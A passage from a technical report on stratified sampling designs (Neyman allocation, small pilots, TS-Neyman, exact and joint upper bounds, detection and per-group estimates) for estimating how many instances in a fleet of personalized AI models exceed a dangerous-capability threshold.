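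The 0.75 in the formula keeps a stratum from losing nearly all its labels when the smaller model's answers always agree. That loss ruined Neyman allocation in some of the image-classifier experiments, where the classifier was confident and wrong. But because a standard deviation here can't exceed 0.5, adding 0.75 means that no stratum's sampling fraction can be more than 1.67 times another's. This limit suited these questions, on which values from 0.5 to 1 worked about equally well in place of 0.75. In the example fleet, the ideal sampling fractions differ by a factor of 14. Adding 0.75 to the true standard deviations there would give 672, 230, 83 and 15 tests, and keep less than a third of the ideal allocation's gain over proportional allocation.

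A fleet evaluator could give instances a short quiz on the same skill, since it has no smaller model to stand in for each one. At one minute each, quizzing 100,000 instances would take 1,667 hours, more than the 1,000 one-hour tests the quizzes are supposed to guide. Quizzing a sample is more realistic. A hundred hours would be enough for 6,000 quizzes. If 3,000 of them went to light instances, and the quiz were as hard to pass as the real threshold, about three of those instances would pass. An easier quiz would give more passes and so a steadier comparison between strata, but the strata might rank differently on it. Nobody seems to have tried any of this on personalized instances.

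Even bad guesses about how much each group varies can't bias the estimate, because the evaluator fixes the allocation before seeing any results from the real test.

### Thirty pilot tests per stratum

A pilot is the most obvious source of estimates for Sₕ because it measures the right outcome on the right instances. Suppose the evaluator of the example fleet uses 120 of the 1,000 tests for a pilot, 30 in each stratum, then estimates Sₕ from the results and puts the estimates into Neyman's formula as if they were the true values. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule.

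The light stratum has no exceedances in 97% of pilots (0.999³⁰), and the moderate stratum has none in 74%. With no exceedances, the calculated Sₕ is zero, so the formula assigns the stratum no further tests. In 72% of pilots, neither stratum gets further tests, though together they hold 290 of the fleet's 940 exceedances.

A typical pilot might find 0, 0, 2 and 9 exceedances in the four strata. If the pilot tests count toward the total, the final allocation is 30, 30, 745 and 195. The evaluator records a rate of zero for light and moderate instances and estimates the fleet's rate at around 0.65%, with a calculated standard error of 0.065 percentage points. The true rate, 0.94%, is more than four of those standard errors away. The calculated error is so small because the light and moderate strata contribute nothing to it, even though 30 tests without an exceedance are compatible with rates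 of up to almost 10%.

In about 15 pilots out of 100, the heavy stratum also shows no exceedance, so all the remaining tests go to the 1,000 extreme instances. The evaluator would then test 910 of them and wrongly conclude that about 0.3% of the fleet exceeds the threshold.

The three pilots in 100 that find a light exceedance raise the average estimate too little to offset the pilots that find none. One exceedance in 30 tests gives an estimated rate of 3.3%, 33 times the true rate, so the light stratum gets several hundred more tests, which bring its estimate down to about 0.2%. Averaged over all pilots, the estimated rate for light instances is about 0.007%, less than a tenth of the true 0.1%.

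A larger pilot is not a practical solution. When the rate is low, Sₕ is close to √pₕ, so its relative error is about half that of pₕ. Estimating Sₕ for light instances to within about 25% requires a pilot that contains four exceedances on average, which means testing 4,000 light instances, or four times the entire budget. The extreme stratum needs far fewer tests. At a rate of 30%, a pilot of 30 tests usually gives a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.5, and the true value is 0.46. A pilot of practical size is therefore informative about strata with high rates, but it can rarely tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

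### When an even split does better

Economists face the same problem in randomized experiments, where Neyman's rule assigns more people to whichever group, treated or untreated, has more variable outcomes. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared the plug-in rule with a 50–50 split, assuming a small pilot and a very large main experiment.

With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, the plug-in rule did worse than the even split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, that range narrowed to 0.81–1.23. Knowing the standard deviations exactly can at most halve the variance of an even split between two groups, but a misleading pilot can increase it without limit.

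The losses in simulations were much smaller than in those extreme worst cases. When the two groups varied equally, the plug-in rule with a pilot of 20 had a mean squared error 2.9% higher than the even split for normal outcomes and 17% to 26% higher for more skewed ones. Blackwell and colleagues had recommended the rule even with small pilots, based on earlier simulations, but Cai and Rafi point out that those simulations used only normally distributed outcomes.

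How misleading a pilot is depends largely on the outcome's kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Cai and Rafi studied a savings experiment in the Philippines where kurtosis was between 67 and 310 because a few clients saved enormous amounts. The plug-in rule would have needed a pilot of about 475 to more than 2,000 people to do better than an even split, and the whole experiment had 1,777.

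For a yes-or-no outcome, the kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 1.8 for the extreme stratum, 18 for the heavy one, 98 for the moderate one and 998 for the light one. Although the outcome can only be 0 or 1, a rare exceedance is as hard to learn about from a small sample as a large fortune that few people have. The comparison is not exact, because a fleet has more than two groups, the groups differ in size, and the main round is only a few times larger than the pilot.

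### Testing one instance at a time

An evaluator can also update the estimated standard deviations throughout testing, instead of fixing the allocation after one pilot. The simplest way is to test a few instances in each stratum, then assign each remaining test to the stratum with the largest gain, calculated from the current estimates. This fails worse than the two-stage version because a stratum with an estimated standard deviation of zero has a gain of zero, so it is never tested again and its estimate is never corrected.

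The algorithm in *TS-Neyman* avoids this by adding randomness (the TS stands for Thompson sampling, a method that makes each choice according to a random draw from the beliefs that fit the data so far):

1. Test at least two instances in each stratum.
2. For each stratum, draw a plausible variance at random, given the results so far.
3. Calculate the gain from one more test as if that variance were true.
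4. Test one more instance from the stratum with the largest gain, and go back to step 2.

The random draws come from a formula that combines the observed variance s² with a starting guess s₀², which counts as much as ν₀ tests:

drawn variance = (ν₀s₀² + (nₕ − 1)s²) / X

Here X is a random number from the chi-square distribution with ν₀ + nₕ − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the evaluator starts from a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome, and gives it the weight of two tests. After five tests with no exceedance, 90% of the drawn variances fall between 0.04 and 0.31. After 300 tests with none, 90% fall between 0.0015 and 0.0019, close to the light stratum's true variance of 0.001. A large stratum with no exceedances therefore keeps getting tests until it has enough to justify a low variance estimate.

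The researchers tested the algorithm on the invented yes-or-no population and the online comments described earlier, and on a second invented population whose outcomes varied continuously. The comments come from the CivilComments dataset, and each comment's outcome was whether a classifier had mislabelled it. The table shows the ratio of each method's mean squared error to that of the ideal allocation, for budgets from 100 to 2,000 tests.

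| Method | Yes-or-no outcomes | Continuous outcomes | CivilComments replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage plug-in | 3.8–37.9 | 2.2–3.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in, largest gain each time | 4.7–78.8 | 1.7–2.4 | 1.8–33.6 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.36–1.42 | 1.01–1.21 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 1.01–1.03 | 0.90–1.08 |

In the replay, the plug-in methods fell further behind the ideal allocation each time the budget increased. The two-stage method's error was 1.3 times the ideal allocation's at 100 tests and 15.7 times at 2,000. More tests reduce the ideal allocation's error, but a plug-in rule puts them in strata it already measures well. At 2,000 tests, the ideal allocation gave 703 tests to the 20% of comments on which the classifier was least confident. TS-Neyman gave them 695, and the largest-gain plug-in rule gave them 1,506.

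Equal allocation performs much closer to TS-Neyman. The replay used 500 repetitions, so each method's mean squared error is uncertain by about 6%, and at some budgets TS-Neyman's lead over equal allocation is not much larger than that. TS-Neyman led at all six budgets, though, and by more on the invented populations. The evidence also doesn't cover error rates as low as those in the example fleet. The lowest rate in any stratum was about 2%, which is 20 times the rate for the fleet's light instances.

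Larger pilots mostly solved the problem for continuous outcomes. In a separate experiment, the largest-gain plug-in rule had errors 1.7 to 3.0 times the ideal after a pilot of two tests per stratum, but within 2% of the ideal after five and nearly equal to it after ten. Five continuous results are much less likely than two to all be close together by chance. But five yes-or-no results with a rate of 0.1% are identical 99.5% of the time.

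This suggests that evaluators should keep the pilot scores as well as the verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 30 of 50 tasks and the 30 light instances in the pilot solve 12 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 6. None of them comes near the threshold, but a normal curve with that average and spread puts about 0.1% of instances above it. Real scores won't follow a normal curve exactly, especially that far from the average, and with 30 scores the resulting estimate of Sₕ could easily be off by a factor of two. In the example fleet, though, an error of that size in either direction for the light stratum raises the variance by only 11%. The evaluator would still count exceedances for the final estimate and use the curve only to divide the tests among the strata.

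### Borrowing information from other groups

Data from other strata can also help estimate the variance of a stratum with no exceedances. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (September 2026) estimates one model's average score on a benchmark by running it several times on each question. Each question acts as a stratum, and the model passes it with some unknown probability. The researchers recorded 1,024 answers per question for six models on 18 sets of questions, then used these records to simulate evaluations with average budgets of 8 to 64 runs per question.

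The researchers first tried a plug-in rule. If the model passed every pilot run of a question, or failed every one, the rule estimated the question's variance as zero and usually gave it only the one further run that the design guaranteed. Even with the best pilot size, chosen in hindsight, the rule reduced the variance by only 6% to 9% compared with giving every question the same number of runs. At a budget of 64 runs, the best pilots used 51 to 59 because the rule needed that many to avoid false estimates of zero variance, which left few runs to allocate.

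Their own method fits a model to all the pilot results together. It estimates how pass rates are spread across the questions, and uses this spread as the starting point for each one. The guessed variance for a question with S passes in m pilot runs is then the average of

(S + a)(m − S + b) / [(m + a + b)(m + a + b + 1)]

where a and b act like passes and failures that the evaluator has already seen. The method learns them from the other questions and averages over their plausible values. If most questions are nearly always passed or nearly always failed, a and b are small, and four failures in four runs count as strong evidence of a low variance. If most pass rates are near one half, the same four failures count for much less. The guess is never zero.

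This method reduced the variance by 13% at 8 runs per question and by 34% at 64, with pilots of only 4 to 17 runs. The ideal allocation would have reduced it by about 60%. In the worst case, the method did 2.4% worse than giving every question the same number of runs. At every budget, its error was 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points lower than that of a version of TS-Neyman that the researchers had adapted to yes-or-no outcomes.

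A fleet with four strata would benefit less from borrowing. The benchmarks had 19 to 100 questions each, enough to learn how pass rates are spread, but four strata give very little information about how exceedance rates are spread. Borrowing would start to be useful with the 12 cells from crossing volume and domain.

### Safeguards for a small budget

With few strata and rare exceedances, simpler protections provide most of the benefit. The table applies some of them to the pilot that found 0, 0, 2 and 9 exceedances. Each variance is calculated as if the evaluator had fixed these numbers of tests in advance.

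| Rule after the pilot | Tests (light, moderate, heavy, extreme) | Variance | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 30, 30, 745, 195 | 32.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.57 |
| Plug-in, with at least 150 tests per stratum | 150, 150, 550, 150 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.26 |
| Rates shrunk toward 1% | 532, 167, 237, 64 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 |
| Equal split if any stratum shows no exceedance | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.22 |
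| Neyman with the true rates | 346, 343, 239, 72 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 |

A floor, meaning a minimum number of tests per stratum, is the easiest protection to explain and check. The TS-Neyman paper also recommends one, partly for a different reason. An algorithm that minimizes the error of one average may hardly test a small group that matters for safety. The floor has to be large enough that the neglected strata no longer dominate the error, so a floor of a few tests would not help much here.

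To shrink the rates, the evaluator adds ten imaginary tests with a 1% exceedance rate to each stratum's pilot. The light stratum's rate rises from zero to 0.1/40, or 0.25%, and the extreme stratum's falls from 30% to 23%. The common value of 1% is close to the pilot's fleet-wide estimate of 0.77%. A poor choice of common value can undo much of the benefit of shrinking. If the evaluator instead adds half an exceedance and half a non-exceedance, a common textbook correction, the light stratum's rate becomes 1.6%. That stratum then gets 632 tests, the extreme one gets 33, and the variance is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶.

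Cai and Rafi looked for ways to move the allocation closer to an equal split. The best compromise in their simulations was to raise the ratio of the estimated standard deviations to a power below one. This works when both estimates are positive, but zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so their rule uses an equal split whenever either group shows no variation. With 30 pilot tests per stratum, the example fleet would trigger this rule 99% of the time, so the pilot would almost never affect the allocation. The equal split still has the lowest variance of the practical rules in the table, because the products NₕSₕ happen to be similar in this fleet. It would do badly if one stratum held 95% of the instances and most of the variation.

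Evaluators need similar caution if they stop testing a stratum once its estimate looks precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test early when the interval around a score narrows to a target width. A long run of failures produces a narrow interval even if a rare success is still to come, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

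In nine trials, optstop cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, with little change in the scores. The lowest success rate in those trials was about 5%, so the safeguard was never triggered, and Pilditch tested it in separate simulations. In another simulation of yes-or-no results, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. In the example fleet, the light stratum is well inside the range where the extra caution applies, and the moderate stratum is at the edge of that range.

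### The final estimate and the schedule

If the pilot influences the main round, the evaluator can't simply pool all the results. Pooling them produced the light stratum's average of 0.007%. Adaptive methods such as TS-Neyman share the problem in a milder form. TS-Neyman's estimate provably converges on the truth as the number of tests grows, but with a limited budget it can still be biased, because early results affect how many later tests each stratum gets.

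*Speculative Evaluation* uses a simple correction. The evaluator calculates one stratified estimate from the pilot and another from the main round's new tests, then combines them:

p̂ = w × p̂(pilot) + (1 − w) × p̂(main)

The evaluator has to fix the weight w before any testing and run at least one new test in every stratum. The pilot estimate is right on average because nothing influenced its allocation. The main estimate is right on average whatever the pilot found, because the pilot results affect only how many instances are tested, not which ones or how they score. A fixed mixture of the two is therefore also right on average, but this would no longer hold if the evaluator chose w after seeing the results.

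In the example fleet, a sensible weight is 0.12, the pilot's share of the tests. If the other 880 tests follow the shrunk allocation (468, 147, 209 and 56), the variance of the combined estimate is 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the correction adds almost no variance. The floor is still important because with only one new test in each of the light and moderate strata, the estimate would be right on average but have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, nearly three times the rate itself.

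Adaptive testing also takes longer because each result must come in before TS-Neyman can choose the next instance. With one-hour tests and a pilot of five per stratum, 1,000 tests would take about 41 days. A pilot followed by one main round could take two hours with enough machines to run each round in parallel. An evaluator could compromise by choosing 50 instances at a time, but nobody has measured how TS-Neyman performs with batches, and the TS-Neyman paper lists batching and delayed results among the conditions it does not cover.

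A long schedule is a particular problem for instances that learn, because an instance tested in the sixth week may have changed since the first. Pilditch warns that changes in a model during testing can invalidate a stopping rule, and that tests must be run in random order. A fleet evaluator should draw each stratum's instances in random order and either finish quickly or test copies of their memories all saved on the same day.

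Even a single pause between pilot and main round leaves machines idle while the last pilot tests finish. In the experiments on benchmark questions, waiting made the whole evaluation take 11% to 34% longer than giving every question the same number of runs. The researchers cut this to between 3% and 11% by starting likely main-round runs before the pilot was complete and discarding those that the final allocation did not need. The discarded work was at most about 2% of the computation. (The timings left out scoring, which can be slow for a test of dangerous skills.)

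To do this safely, the evaluator needs a numbered random list of instances for each stratum before testing begins. If the final allocation assigns 209 new tests to heavy instances, the evaluator counts the first 209 on the list, even if number 212 finished before number 40. Instances with large memories may take longer to test and exceed the threshold more often, in which case keeping the first 209 tests to finish would underestimate the rate.

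## Allocating for upper bounds, for detection and for each group's own figure

Neyman allocation minimizes the error in estimating one number, the exceedance rate of the whole fleet. A provider may instead need to know how high that rate could plausibly be, whether any instance exceeds the threshold, or what the rate is in each domain or class of tenant. An allocation that is efficient for some estimates may be inefficient for others, as Valliant and Gentle point out in *An Application Of Mathematical Programming To Sample Allocation*. In the example fleet, these questions require very different samples.

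### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The usual upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which should lie above the true rate in 95% of samples. This assumes that estimates are normally distributed around the true rate and that their spread can be estimated accurately from the sample, but neither assumption holds when there are few exceedances.

Neyman allocation gives the light stratum 346 tests, which find no exceedance 71% of the time (0.999³⁴⁶). The estimated rate and standard deviation are then zero, as in the small pilots, and so is the upper bound. Since the true rate is 0.1%, the nominal 95% upper bound holds in only 29% of samples.

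The same error affects the fleet-wide bound, where it is harder to see. Suppose the tests find 0, 3, 12 and 22 exceedances in the four strata, as in the earlier example. The estimate is 0.85%, with an estimated standard error of 0.16 percentage points, and the bound is 1.11%. The light stratum adds nothing to that standard error, although it holds 70% of the instances. Over many samples, a bound calculated this way falls below the true rate of 0.94% about one time in nine instead of one in twenty, nearly always because the sample contains no light exceedances. If the light rate were 0.4%, the bound would be too low about one time in seven. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a textbook chapter with worked code, warns that such intervals can contain the true value far less often than their stated confidence level, even when samples are large.

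### An exact bound for one stratum

An exact bound avoids the normal curve. It is the highest rate at which a result as low as the observed one would still occur 5% of the time. If n tests find nothing, the bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 346 tests, the upper bound is 0.86%, or about 600 of the 70,000 light instances. If the tests find one or more exceedances, the left side becomes the chance of finding that many or fewer. The next table applies this to the whole sample.

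| Stratum | Tests | Exceedances found | Estimated instances | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound in instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 346 | 0 | 0 | 0.86% | 600 |
| Moderate | 343 | 3 | 190 | 2.2% | 490 |
| Heavy | 239 | 12 | 350 | 8.0% | 560 |
| Extreme | 72 | 22 | 310 | 41% | 410 |

The light stratum is the safest part of the fleet, with the lowest rate, but it has the highest upper bound in instances because each of its tests represents 202 instances. It therefore limits what the provider can rule out.

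More tests lower the light stratum's upper bound slowly. Getting it to 0.2% takes 1,497 tests with no exceedances, and at the true rate of 0.1% the chance of seeing none in that many tests is only 22%.

### The cost of adding the bounds

The four bounds in the table add up to about 2,070 instances, or 2.1% of the fleet. However, each one fails in up to 5% of samples, so the chance that all four hold may be as low as 0.95⁴, or 81%. Wright suggested in 1991 raising the confidence of each bound until the joint confidence is 95%. With four strata, each bound needs 0.95^(1/4), or 98.7%, confidence. The bound for the light stratum then rises to about 880 instances and the sum to about 2,580, which is 2.6% of the fleet and three times the estimate.

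This is wasteful because it allows for bad luck in all four strata at once, which is very unlikely, and the waste grows with the number of strata. If the evaluator tests 1% of every stratum and finds no exceedances, the four bounds add up to about 1,640 instances. But if the fleet held 300 exceedances, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the evaluator can rule out 300 or more with 95% confidence, however they are spread across the strata.

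### Joint bounds

Wendell and Schmee (1996) built their bound from the stratified estimate itself. To check whether the fleet could hold 1,500 exceedances, the evaluator considers every way of dividing 1,500 among the strata. For each division, they calculate the chance that a new sample would give an estimate as low as the observed 0.85%. If the chance is at least 5% for any division, the evaluator can't rule out 1,500. The bound is the largest total the evaluator can't rule out.

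Checking every division is slow. According to *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, 300 exceedances can be divided among ten strata of 400 units each in about 6.3 × 10¹⁶ ways. The chapter proposes a faster method. For each stratum, it calculates the probability of finding as few exceedances as the tests did, given a supposed number in that stratum. It then combines these probabilities with Fisher's method, which multiplies the sum of their logarithms by −2 and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per stratum.

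The evaluator can find the worst division by adding supposed exceedances one at a time, each to the stratum where it lowers the probability least. This works because, within a stratum, each added exceedance lowers the logarithm of the probability more than the one before. Assigning tests by largest gain works for the same reason.

The next table gives all the bounds for the sample of 0, 3, 12 and 22 exceedances.

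| Method | Upper bound on the fleet's rate | Instances | Light instances among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus 1.645 standard errors | 1.1% | 1,110 | 0 |
| Wendell and Schmee | 1.8% | 1,770 | 1,740 |
| Fisher's method | 2.1% | 2,130 | 1,380 |
| Sum of four 98.7% bounds | 2.6% | 2,580 | 880 |

Both joint methods put most of the possible exceedances in the light stratum, since the tests there can miss the most.

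The chapter's own examples show the same order in most cases. In a population of 10,000 with three strata, 150 tests found two, one and no exceedances in the respective strata, which gives an estimated total of 193. The upper bounds on that total were 471 with Wendell and Schmee's method, 716 with Fisher's and 1,133 with added bounds. When 75 tests in a population of 300 found no exceedances, the three methods gave bounds of 10, 16 and 23, respectively.

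Fisher's method gave a slightly lower bound than Wendell and Schmee's when the strata differed greatly. With 20 exceedances in 30 tests in one stratum of 100 and none in 30 in another, Fisher's bound was 83 and Wendell and Schmee's was 85. On a similar example with four strata, Fisher's method took less than a second, while Wendell and Schmee's had not finished after a week. But Fisher's method is very cautious, since its 95% bound held in 99.9% of 1,000 simulated samples.

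Stratified samples with yes-or-no results are also common outside surveys, for example in election audits where counties draw their ballots separately. Li, Spertus and Stark (2025), in *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments*, present three valid methods for randomized experiments with strata. The simplest sets cautious limits for each group in each stratum and combines them, much as Wright's method does. The other two differ from it in precision and computing time.

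### Allocating for a low bound

The bound depends on the allocation as well as the method. Suppose the provider expects to find no exceedances, perhaps because the model is new and few instances have stored anything. The chance of missing every exceedance depends on the sampling fractions of the strata that contain them. In the worst case they all lie in the stratum with the lowest fraction, f, so the bound is about 3/f instances.

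An evaluator who expects to find no exceedances can get the lowest upper bound by making the smallest sampling fraction as large as possible. Proportional allocation does this by giving every stratum the same fraction. With 1,000 tests and no exceedances, it bounds the number of exceeding instances in the fleet at about 300, compared with about 600 under Neyman allocation, which tests only 0.5% of light instances. However, proportional allocation is the worst allocation for estimating the rate in the example fleet.

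### Finding at least one exceedance

Sometimes a single exceedance settles the matter. If a provider claims that none of its deployed instances exceeds the threshold, one counterexample refutes the claim. The chance that a sample misses every exceedance is about

(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

Each additional test in a stratum multiplies the chance of finding no exceedance by 1 − pₕ, whatever the stratum's size, as long as the sample is a small part of the stratum. Every test should therefore go to the stratum with the highest rate. The next table gives the number of tests each design needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one exceedance in the example fleet.

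| Design | Approximate tests needed | Split (light, moderate, heavy, extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| All in the extreme stratum | 9 | 0, 0, 0, 9 |
| Equal | 29 | 7, 7, 7, 8 |
| Neyman | 72 | 25, 25, 17, 5 |
| Proportional | 298 | 209, 65, 21, 3 |
| All in the light stratum | 2,995 | 2,995, 0, 0, 0 |

Neyman allocation needs eight times as many tests as the best design because it puts 93% of its tests in strata with rates of 5% or less. With a budget of 20 tests, it would have only a 50% chance of finding an exceedance.

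The extreme stratum is the best choice only if it has the highest rate. The busiest instances may not be the strongest, because stored experience made some agents less capable in experiments by Song and colleagues, as did out-of-date experience in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Either way, nine tests without an exceedance would be weak evidence, since they are compatible with a rate of up to 28% among extreme instances and provide no information about the other 99,000.

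An evaluator who doesn't know where to look can choose a rate that would be worrying in any stratum and run enough tests to detect it in each one. Detecting a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 tests, whether the stratum has 1,000 instances or 70,000. Four strata need 236 tests, so equal allocation is the safe choice. If the worry is instead a fixed number of instances, such as 50 that share a dangerous skill, the number of tests depends on stratum size. The 50 could be in any stratum, so the evaluator has to test 5.8% of each one, or about 5,800 instances in total.

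Detection also doesn't require a random sample. An evaluator can test the instances that look most suspicious, such as those with stored skills for network intrusion, because any instance that exceeds the threshold is a counterexample however the evaluator found it. But these results can't go into the estimate of the fleet's rate unless the evaluator treats the hand-picked instances as a take-all stratum.

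Finding an exceedance is much easier than finding out which group has the highest rate. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) studied one model in m environments, each with its own unknown error rate. They proved that if the environments are unrelated, estimating every rate to within ε takes at least on the order of m/ε² tests. Estimating only the worst rate is no easier, since any environment could be the worst. Overlapping environments need fewer tests because they can share test questions, but strata do not overlap.

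This result concerns environments for one model, but it also applies to strata, since the tester estimates separate unknown rates in both cases. The proof uses rates close to one half, where yes-or-no results vary most. Strata with rates near 1% need fewer tests for the same absolute error, though the total number of tests still grows with the number of strata.

### A figure for every group

A provider may want a usable exceedance rate for each domain or class of tenant. If it knows nothing about the rates, it needs 278 tests per group for a standard error of 3 percentage points, or 2,780 tests for ten domains. If every rate were about 5%, 53 tests per group would give the same standard error.

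Equal allocation is the obvious choice for estimating each group's own figure, because proportional allocation can leave a small group with almost no tests. In 2004, Costa, Satorra and Ventura proposed a compromise that takes a weighted average of the two allocations, for example half of each. Keto and Pahkinen (2017) describe it in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*.

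Bankier's power allocation (1988) offers another range of compromises. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, write it as

nₕ = n × Nₕᵃ / Σ Nₖᵃ

where the power a lies between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives equal allocation and a power of 1 gives proportional allocation. With a power of one half, known as square-root allocation, a group that is 100 times as large gets ten times as many tests.

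This version uses only the sizes of the groups. Bankier's original rule also multiplies by each group's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its average, because the rule is designed to give a low *relative* error in every group. This is a poor goal when exceedances are rare, because the coefficient of variation is about 1/√pₕ for small pₕ and so is largest where exceedances are rarest. With a power of one half, the original rule would give 816 of the 1,000 tests to light instances and five to extreme ones. Getting a standard error of 8% of the light group's rate would require testing about 48,000 of the 70,000 light instances, but for most safety decisions it is enough to know that the rate is well below 1%.

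The next table compares six designs, each with 1,000 tests, on the example fleet. The groups are the four volume strata, and the columns give the standard error of each rate in percentage points.

| Design | Tests (light, moderate, heavy, extreme) | Fleet | Light | Moderate | Heavy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 346, 343, 239, 72 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Proportional | 700, 220, 70, 10 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 2.6 | 14.4 |
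| Square root | 501, 281, 158, 60 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 475, 235, 160, 130 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Equal | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Neyman, at least 150 per stratum | 317, 314, 219, 150 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Except for proportional allocation, the designs estimate the fleet's rate with nearly the same precision. They differ much more for the extreme stratum, where the standard error ranges from 2.5 to 5.7 points.

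Square-root allocation does well here partly because the smaller strata happen to vary more. Molefe and Clark tested power allocation on the 26 cantons of Switzerland, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million, with a sample of 10,000 people. They chose the power by computer to minimize a combined error for the cantons and the country. The result was almost as good as the best possible allocation in most cases and about 3% worse in the least favourable one. However, they assumed that every canton has the same standard deviation, whereas the standard deviations in the example fleet differ by a factor of 14.

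Their estimates for each canton also combined its own data with a prediction from the whole country. Molefe (2022) notes that with this kind of estimate, the mathematically best design may give the smallest groups no sample, since the prediction can stand in for data. But a prediction based on marketing assistants is a poor substitute for data from a small chemistry group. In those studies, simpler designs that sample every group performed nearly as well as the best design.

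### Several precision targets at once

An evaluator can also state how precise each figure must be and look for the cheapest sample that meets every target. Bethel (1989) gave a formula and a simple algorithm for this problem in *Sample allocation in multivariate surveys*. For each figure, the design has to satisfy a limit of the form

Σ Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ ≤ limit

where the sum runs over the strata that the figure covers, and each capability that the evaluator tests has its own Sₕ. (The finite-population correction makes the limits slightly easier to meet.) Groups that cut across the strata, such as tenant classes in a fleet stratified by volume, add limits of their own. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) studies this case with data from Canada's monthly retail survey.

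In the example fleet, suppose the provider wants a standard error of 0.20 points for the fleet's rate and no more than 3 points for any stratum. Neyman allocation with 1,000 tests meets the first target but leaves the extreme stratum with a standard error of 5.2 points. Meeting both targets by enlarging the whole Neyman sample would take about 2,650 tests. The smallest design that meets both uses 1,075 tests, with 330 in the light stratum, 327 in the moderate, 228 in the heavy and 190 in the extreme.

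Bethel also derived a formula for how much the cost of sampling changes when one precision limit changes, which is useful because these limits are often arbitrary. Here, relaxing the extreme stratum's limit from 3 points to 3.5 would save 36 tests, and tightening it to 2.5 would add 56.

*More with Less* (Tam, 2026) compared the two approaches on a synthetic population of one million people in 100 strata and ten regions. The targets were a standard error of at most 3% of the national figure and 8% of each regional figure, for employment, unemployment and hours worked. Unemployment was the hardest to estimate because only about 4% of people were unemployed. Neyman allocation needed 68,697 people to meet the national target for unemployment, and the standard error in the worst region was still 13.5%. Bethel's method met all the targets with 91,308 people, about a third more.

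Tam then cut the sample to 18,262 by using a statistical model that draws on data from other regions to estimate each region's figure. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in 1,000 simulated samples, but the population was simulated from the same kind of model used in the analysis, which favours the method. In one sample, the model's unemployment estimate for one region was off by 43%, because the model pulls estimates for unusual regions toward the average. This matters for a fleet because the provider often most needs to know about the group that differs most from the average.

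### Fixing the aim before testing

The three aims need different allocations. If the tests find nothing, the upper bound is lowest when the same share of every stratum has been tested, which puts most tests on light instances. Detection is quickest when all the tests go to the extreme stratum, and separate figures for each group need a more even split. Tests can't be moved to other strata once they have been run, so there is a strong case for deciding the aim first.

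The choice of method also matters. Suppose a provider has promised to act if the 95% upper bound on the fleet's exceedance rate is above 2%. With the sample of 0, 3, 12 and 22 exceedances, the provider would not have to act under Wendell and Schmee's bound of 1.8%, but would under Fisher's method or the sum of the stratum bounds. All three methods are valid if the evaluator chooses one in advance, but an evaluator who calculates all three and reports the lowest bound no longer has a 95% guarantee. Choosing among groups causes a similar problem. If a provider publishes separate 95% bounds for 40 domains, about two of them may be too low, and the domains with the most reassuring results are more likely to be among them.

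The choice arguably matters less, however, because a minimum number of tests per stratum serves several aims tolerably well. In the last row of the table, a floor of 150 tests raises the standard error of the fleet's rate by only about 2% and reduces that of the extreme stratum's rate by a third. It also gives a 95% chance of finding an exceedance in any stratum where at least 2% of instances exceed. In the Swiss study, requiring at least 113 people per canton usually raised the combined error by less than 2%, and by 4% when large cantons counted most.

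Detection also needs few extra tests if the evaluator tests the extreme stratum first. In the example fleet, the first nine of those tests have a 96% chance of including an exceedance. They still count toward the estimate, as long as the evaluator completes the whole planned sample regardless of the early results.

The floor does not help with the upper bound, because it takes tests away from the light stratum. If 317 light tests find nothing, that stratum's upper bound is 0.94%, compared with 0.86% under Neyman allocation and 0.43% under proportional allocation. A provider whose decision depends on an upper bound therefore has to allocate tests for it from the start, or run more tests later on the instances that seem least likely to exceed.

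## When the usage records are unreliable

Every allocation so far relies on usage records to determine which instances exist, how busy they are and what they work on. These records, most of which providers collect automatically, have gaps and mistakes. Listing an instance in the wrong stratum makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Omitting an instance from the list usually biases the estimate, as does moving tested instances to their correct stratum without adjusting anything else.

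### How records go wrong

Records often cover only part of what a customer does. The study of business customers by Chatterji and colleagues includes only activity inside ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces. It leaves out personal accounts, other subscription plans and the API, which lets a customer's own software call the model. An engineering team that had built its own agent on the API could look almost idle in such data, even if that agent were the customer's most capable instance.

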